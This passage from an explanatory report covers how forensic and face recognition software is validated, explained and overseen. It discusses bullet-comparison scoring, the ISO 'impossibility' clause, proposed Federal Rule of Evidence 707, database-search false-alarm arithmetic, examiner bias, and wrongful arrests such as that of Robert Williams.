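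Their solution is to match the model's steps to the examiner's. A gun barrel scratches a bullet in several separate strips around its surface, often six. An examiner lines up two bullets under a microscope, finds a pair of strips that agree, then rotates both bullets together to check the other five pairs. Software can score all 36 possible pairs of strips and combine the results into one score for the two bullets. If the same gun fired both, the high scores should fall on six pairs that follow the same order around each bullet.

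An examiner who sees only the combined score has to accept or reject it as a whole. If the screen shows the score for each pair, she can see that five agree and one does not, and then check under the microscope whether the sixth strip is damaged. The framework is meant to build the right amount of trust without burdening examiners with numbers. Experiments are needed to test whether such a display improves their conclusions, since the displays of uncertainty described in the last section often failed to help.

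Checking software step by step is harder for DNA and voice evidence. An analyst can look at the peaks for one locus and ask why the software assigned a low weight to a profile, but no one can listen for the thousands of features a neural network extracts from a voice. Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, sets a standard that covers both. A reviewer must be able to explain what the tool did, recognise when it might be wrong and describe how it influenced their thinking. Osborne also urges laboratories to decide, before buying a tool, what will happen when an examiner disagrees with it.

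### Claims of impossibility

An examiner can overstate even a cautious likelihood ratio when putting it into words. ISO 21043-4, the international standard for interpreting forensic evidence, requires examiners to assess likelihood ratios. It also permits a categorical opinion, such as "this gun fired the bullet", if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. In their 2026 critique, *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that this clause brings back the certainty that likelihood ratios were meant to replace.

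They divide the alternatives into two sets. An examiner actively considers some and rules them out. By saying "impossible", the examiner also dismisses the rest without examining them, and these may include every other gun in the world. They argue that general scientific knowledge cannot justify this dismissal for a single past event, and that the authority to make it belongs to the court. They also ask who will feel qualified to challenge an expert who says something is impossible.

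The standard offers some protection because it treats categorical conclusions as opinions, not facts, and its example is an exclusion rather than an identification. Exclusions are easier to defend, for instance when a clean DNA profile from one person differs from the suspect's at ten loci. But the clause does not restrict examiners to exclusions.

The formula for the log-likelihood-ratio cost (C_llr) supports the critics. An examiner who calls it "impossible" that two samples came from different sources puts a zero in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which makes the ratio infinite. If the examiner makes this claim about even one different-source pair in a test, the C_llr is also infinite, however well the examiner did on the other pairs.

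A finite ratio such as 10¹⁷ can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory's sample mix-ups make one innocent suspect in 10,000 appear to match. The probability of a reported match if the suspect is innocent is then at least 1 in 10,000, so the report cannot justify a ratio above about 10,000. The figure of 10¹⁷ describes only the comparison of two charts and assumes that each came from the right sample.

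### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party that calls an expert to show that the testimony is based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule covers an analyst who presents a STRmix result, but it does not clearly cover a police officer who runs a voice comparison program and prints the result while knowing nothing about how the program works.

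The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to apply the requirements for expert testimony to machine output presented without an expert. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, and the public could comment until February 2026. Trial lawyers objected that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts.

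According to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee responded in May by replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", adding a duty to notify the other side and normally requiring an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The explanatory note to the revised draft is similar to the consensus on voice comparison. Judges would consider whether someone had validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether the training data represented the relevant population. They would also consider whether independent evaluators had access to the system, which relates to NIST's complaint about DNA software. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, although an expert could overcome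 this by using validation studies to show a low error rate.

The committee chose to consult technology experts first, rather than recommend adopting the revised draft or publishing it for further comment. At the meeting on 15 October 2026, the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project (*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

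Rule 707 is still only a proposal. Even if the judiciary adopted it, it would have a limited effect on DNA and voice evidence, because experts normally present such evidence and the rule would not bind state courts such as the one that tried Hillary. It would be useful mainly for preventing a party from avoiding questions about validation by not calling an expert.

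## Limits of face recognition in criminal investigations

Police mostly use face recognition to find a suspect, then build the case on other evidence. A search can therefore lead to an arrest long before a judge asks whether anyone tested the software on pictures like the one in the case.

Each step in a face recognition search has its own limit. Suppose a shop's camera films a man stealing a phone. An officer sends a still from the video to a unit that searches a database of 12 million photographs. The software returns a list of similar faces, an examiner compares them with the still, and a detective decides what to do about the examiner's choice.

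| Step | Limit | Signal | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | The face is tiny, blurred or turned away | Pixels between the eyes, angle of the head | The officer who picks the frame |
| Quality check | The picture is unlike those in the software's tests | Quality score, named defects | The search operator, if the unit runs a check |
| Search | The thief is not in the database, or his photo is old | Weak top score | The search operator |
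| Candidate list | Every face on it belongs to a stranger | No score above the threshold | The operator and perhaps the examiner |
| Comparison | The still is too poor for a person to judge | The examiner's doubt, or a second examiner who disagrees | The examiners |
| Decision | Nothing but resemblance points to the suspect | A case file without independent evidence | The detective, and a judge if the warrant request discloses it |

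The detective sees few of these signals unless someone passes them on.

### The still and the quality check

In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) calls the conditions in which the software should work the "capture envelope". In his example, the head may turn or nod by up to 5 degrees and tilt by up to 8. The angle from a camera near a shop's ceiling easily exceeds these limits.

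A bad picture can lead to false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that both errors become more common as the head turns. In another of his examples, pictures of two different people got a high similarity score when one picture measured only 32 × 24 pixels. A picture that small contains little detail that distinguishes one person from another, so the score probably reflects other features, such as blur.

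These results support the rule of Phillips and Przybocki that a system designed for frontal faces should refuse to compare two faces seen at an angle. But the angle at which a system should refuse changes as software improves. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him in profile. A police force that still refused every turned face would lose good leads. However, his demonstration covers one man who was in the database, so it tests only whether the algorithms miss a true match. Before a force accepts profile pictures, someone has to measure how often they produce high scores for strangers.

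Software can measure many of these conditions. The international standard for measuring the quality of face images is ISO/IEC 29794-5, *Biometric sample quality* (2025). The University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* lists some of its measures, such as sharpness, even lighting, head pose, distance between the eyes and whether the mouth is closed. Quality here means usefulness to recognition software, so a sharp photo of a turned head can score badly. An open-source program called OFIQ carries out the standard's measurements, according to *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

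The tool is better suited to border control than to burglary investigations. *OFIQ*, a set of answers from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border databases, explains that the measures compare a picture with the requirements for passport-style portraits, which nearly every surveillance still would fail to meet. A police force therefore needs its own quality threshold. It could find one by filming volunteers on local cameras and checking at what quality the search starts to return the wrong people with high match scores. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's test of software that detects specific defects in an image. Such software can show the officer whether another frame might help.

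King (2023), in *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, proposes that police check the quality of a face image before any search and asks for stronger safeguards in investigations of low-level crimes. The stronger safeguards follow from weighing errors against referrals, since finding a phone thief is worth less than finding a kidnapper. But a false accusation of kidnapping harms an innocent person at least as much as a false accusation of theft. So although a serious crime can justify searching with a worse image, it also calls for more evidence before an arrest.

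### How accurate the search is

The most accurate algorithms fail to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches with good portraits and 12 million people in the database, according to a NIST finding quoted by King. Grother, Ngan and Watson show in *NIST Symposium* that one developer's miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with 1.6 million people in the database and a false alarm rate of 1%.

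Results on "poor" images can be almost as good. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in NIST's March 2025 update, the algorithm in eleventh place ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches with low-quality webcam images. However, a person in front of a webcam is usually close to it and roughly facing it, while the thief in the shop is neither close to the camera nor facing it.

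Video of moving people is closer to his case. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

| Footage | People in the database | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
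| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers allowed between 1 and 200 false matches depending on the footage. The television clips are hard because heads are often turned and the database photos are irregular. In a separate long-range test, the software could recognise people at 300 metres but did much worse at 650 metres. A video clip gives the software many frames to choose from, whereas an officer who submits a single image has already chosen the frame.

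A search can also fail because of the photograph in the database. Grother reports that an algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the database photo was taken in their early teens and the search photo ten years later.

All these miss rates cover only people who are in the database. They don't measure how often the top match in a real police search is an innocent person, which also depends on the share of culprits who have no photo there. A police force could estimate that share from cases it later solved by other means, though those cases may be easier than the rest.

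### Why the list always has a top entry

To make a candidate list, the software calculates how similar the still is to each of the 12 million photographs and returns the most similar ones, say the top eight. It does this even if the thief has no photo in the database, in which case the list contains the eight strangers who look most like him. Grother therefore gives the software a false alarm rate of 100% for such searches.

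Grother and colleagues describe a test in which ten algorithms used a photo of Ngan's sister to search a database of 12 million mugshots that also contained Ngan's photo. All ten ranked Ngan first. The scores were weak, but an investigator could not tell that from the ranking.

An investigator also cannot learn much from a score without comparing it with the threshold for that algorithm and database. Grother and colleagues point out that scores are not probabilities or "percentage matches", and that each developer uses its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 30 to 70.

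With a threshold, the software returns only candidates who score above it. If nobody does, it returns no candidates, which is a form of abstention. In Grother's illustration, the top scores are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, so a threshold of 3.0 leaves one candidate and a threshold of 3.2 would leave none.

The threshold has to rise with the size of the database. If the chance that two different people score above it is *f*, and the database contains *N* strangers whose scores are independent, then:

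chance of at least one false candidate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| Chance for one pair of strangers | 10,000 people | 1.6 million people | 12 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 80% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.16% | 1.2% |

According to Grother, Apple claims a false match rate of one in a million for unlocking a phone with a face. At that rate, a search of 12 million photographs would still falsely match about 12 strangers on average. Assuming that the comparisons are independent is also optimistic, since twins and siblings can score highly against each other.

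False alarm rates also differ between groups. At a threshold with a nominal rate of 1 false alarm in 500 searches, one of Grother's charts shows a rate of 1 in 16 for women born in East Asia and about 1 in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe. A detective who knows only the nominal rate would trust a match for a woman born in East Asia far too much.

A threshold also excludes some culprits. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches with poor-quality stills, and the culprit is in the database for half of them. Suppose also that when the culprit is not in the database, the examiner wrongly picks someone from one in ten of the lists she receives.

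| | Eight faces, no threshold | Threshold with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit in the database: lists that include him | 490 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Culprit absent: lists the examiner receives | 500 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Innocent people she picks from those lists | 50 | 0.5 |

The threshold loses 90 culprits and prevents about 50 innocent people from being picked. The strangers who pass it look more like the culprit than most, so the examiner will probably do worse on those five lists. But even if she picked someone from all five, she would pick only a tenth as many innocent people as without the threshold.

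These gains disappear if the operator can lower the threshold whenever a search returns nothing. Grother describes such a search with Clearview's software. A threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the operator may try 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Both may be worth checking, but the detective should know that they scored below the usual threshold.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes another signal for cases where the database holds several photos of the top candidate. If he is the man in the still, his other photos should also rank high, whereas a lookalike's other photos are more likely to be scattered further down the list. The method works only with recent recognition software.

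### What the examiner adds

Police forces rely on examiners to catch the software's mistakes, but comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*, gave people candidate lists from a passport system. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily were no more accurate than students, although specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

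Poor image quality limits people as well as software. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that police have well-defined image-quality thresholds for the software but none for the humans who review its results. Participants compared a good reference photo with progressively smaller versions of a face. With 10 pixels between the pupils they did about as well as guessing, and with 5 they did worse, yet their average confidence stayed at 70% or more. An examiner's confidence therefore can't replace a minimum resolution, and the quality check used for the software should also apply to the images examiners review.

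The best-known argument for combining people and software comes from *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of faces on a scale from certainly the same person to certainly different people. Their accuracy is given as AUROC, the measure used earlier for novelty scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

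| Who judged the pairs | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| People with exceptional face memory | 0.83 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One examiner and the best algorithm, averaged | 1.00 |

The examiners never saw the algorithm's scores. The researchers averaged those scores with the examiners' judgements afterwards, so an accurate result from one could offset an error in the other.

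In police work, the examiner normally sees the system's result before comparing the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to rate pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a computer or another person. Volunteers' ratings shifted towards the label, whether the pair showed one person or two, but they became no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The supposed source of the label made no difference. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, found that people became more accurate when they saw the decisions of a highly accurate system. But they remained less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and failed to correct many of its errors.

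These experiments used pairs of faces. A database search makes the problem worse because the software has already picked the most similar face out of 12 million. If that face belongs to an innocent man, his score is high because the search selects for resemblance, so averaging it with the examiner's rating would count the resemblance twice. The examiner has to find something the software missed. Grother suggests that people may be better at ruling someone out, for example by noticing a small mark that appears in only one of the pictures.

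A police force can protect an examiner's independence with a few simple steps. The examiner can write down the visible features of the face in the still before seeing any candidates, then receive the candidates in random order without scores. A second examiner can judge the chosen face without knowing that anyone chose it. The unit can also occasionally include a list known to lack the culprit, without telling examiners, to measure how often they pick someone anyway.

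### Robert Williams and later arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a face recognition search on a dark, grainy still of a man in a baseball cap who was not facing the camera. The search ranked an old driving licence photo of Williams ninth, and an examiner selected it. The resulting report called the match an investigative lead and stated that it was not probable cause for an arrest.

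Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

There were signs of the system's limits at almost every step, in the picture, the ranking and the warning on the report. The lineup then added almost no new evidence, although it seemed to. A search finds the person in millions who looks most like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit well, or has studied the same video, is likely to pick that person too.

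In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a lineup that directly follows one. The settlement also requires the department to train officers on the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

Many other forces rely on a warning. Under the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy*, a search result is only an investigative lead and "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". Investigators must establish any connection to the crime through further work. The warning is sensible, but the report on Williams carried much the same one. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people after face recognition matches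 without independent evidence against them.

New York police repeated much of the Detroit sequence in 2025. The New York Times reported that August that a search using a grainy still had listed Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, among six possible matches for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. She picked his photo from a lineup. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. That same month, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee after face recognition linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee.

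In both cases, the evidence that cleared the suspect already existed on the day of the arrest. Nobody can see whether a detective took a warning seriously, so it would be easier to enforce a rule requiring detectives to look for such evidence and list what they found in the warrant request, where a judge can see if the list is empty.

### Four readers of one weak match

Phillips and Przybocki describe four audiences that might need a face match explained: a law officer, a detective, a jury and a convict. They differ in how quickly they must act and how much detail they need. The officer, who has to decide whether to bring someone in for questioning, needs only a minimal explanation of why the system reported a match. The detective needs enough detail to support an arrest. The jury needs a plain account of how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations, and the convict may want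 the smallest details for her appeal.

Suppose the search for the phone thief returned nobody at the usual threshold of 45. With the threshold lowered to 42, it returned one man, who scored 43.1 against a still in which the thief's head is turned by 40 degrees.

| Reader | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
| Officer | "Possible lead only. No one passed the usual threshold. Do not detain on this basis." |
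| Detective | The still and its defects, the score and both thresholds, the chance that the thief is not in the database, and what evidence could rule the man out |
| Jury | How often the software and examiner together pick the wrong person from stills like this one, including when the culprit is absent, or that nobody has tested this |
| Convict | The original video, every edit to the still, the software version, all searches and thresholds, the full candidate list and the examiner's notes |

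The message to the officer can be short, but it must include the system's limit as well as any reasons for the match, although Phillips and Przybocki's description might suggest that reasons are enough. The officer has the least time to think, so she is the least able to discover the limit herself.

The list leaves out the defendant, who comes between the detective and the jury. Prosecutors dropped the charges against both Robert and Trevis Williams, so no jury or convict ever read about those matches. A defendant needs roughly the information the table lists for the convict, but before trial or any plea bargain. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence such details, including the system's error rates and the other candidates it returned. The unit can comply with such an order only if it saved these details on the day of the search,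 because suppliers regularly update the software and the database keeps gaining new faces.
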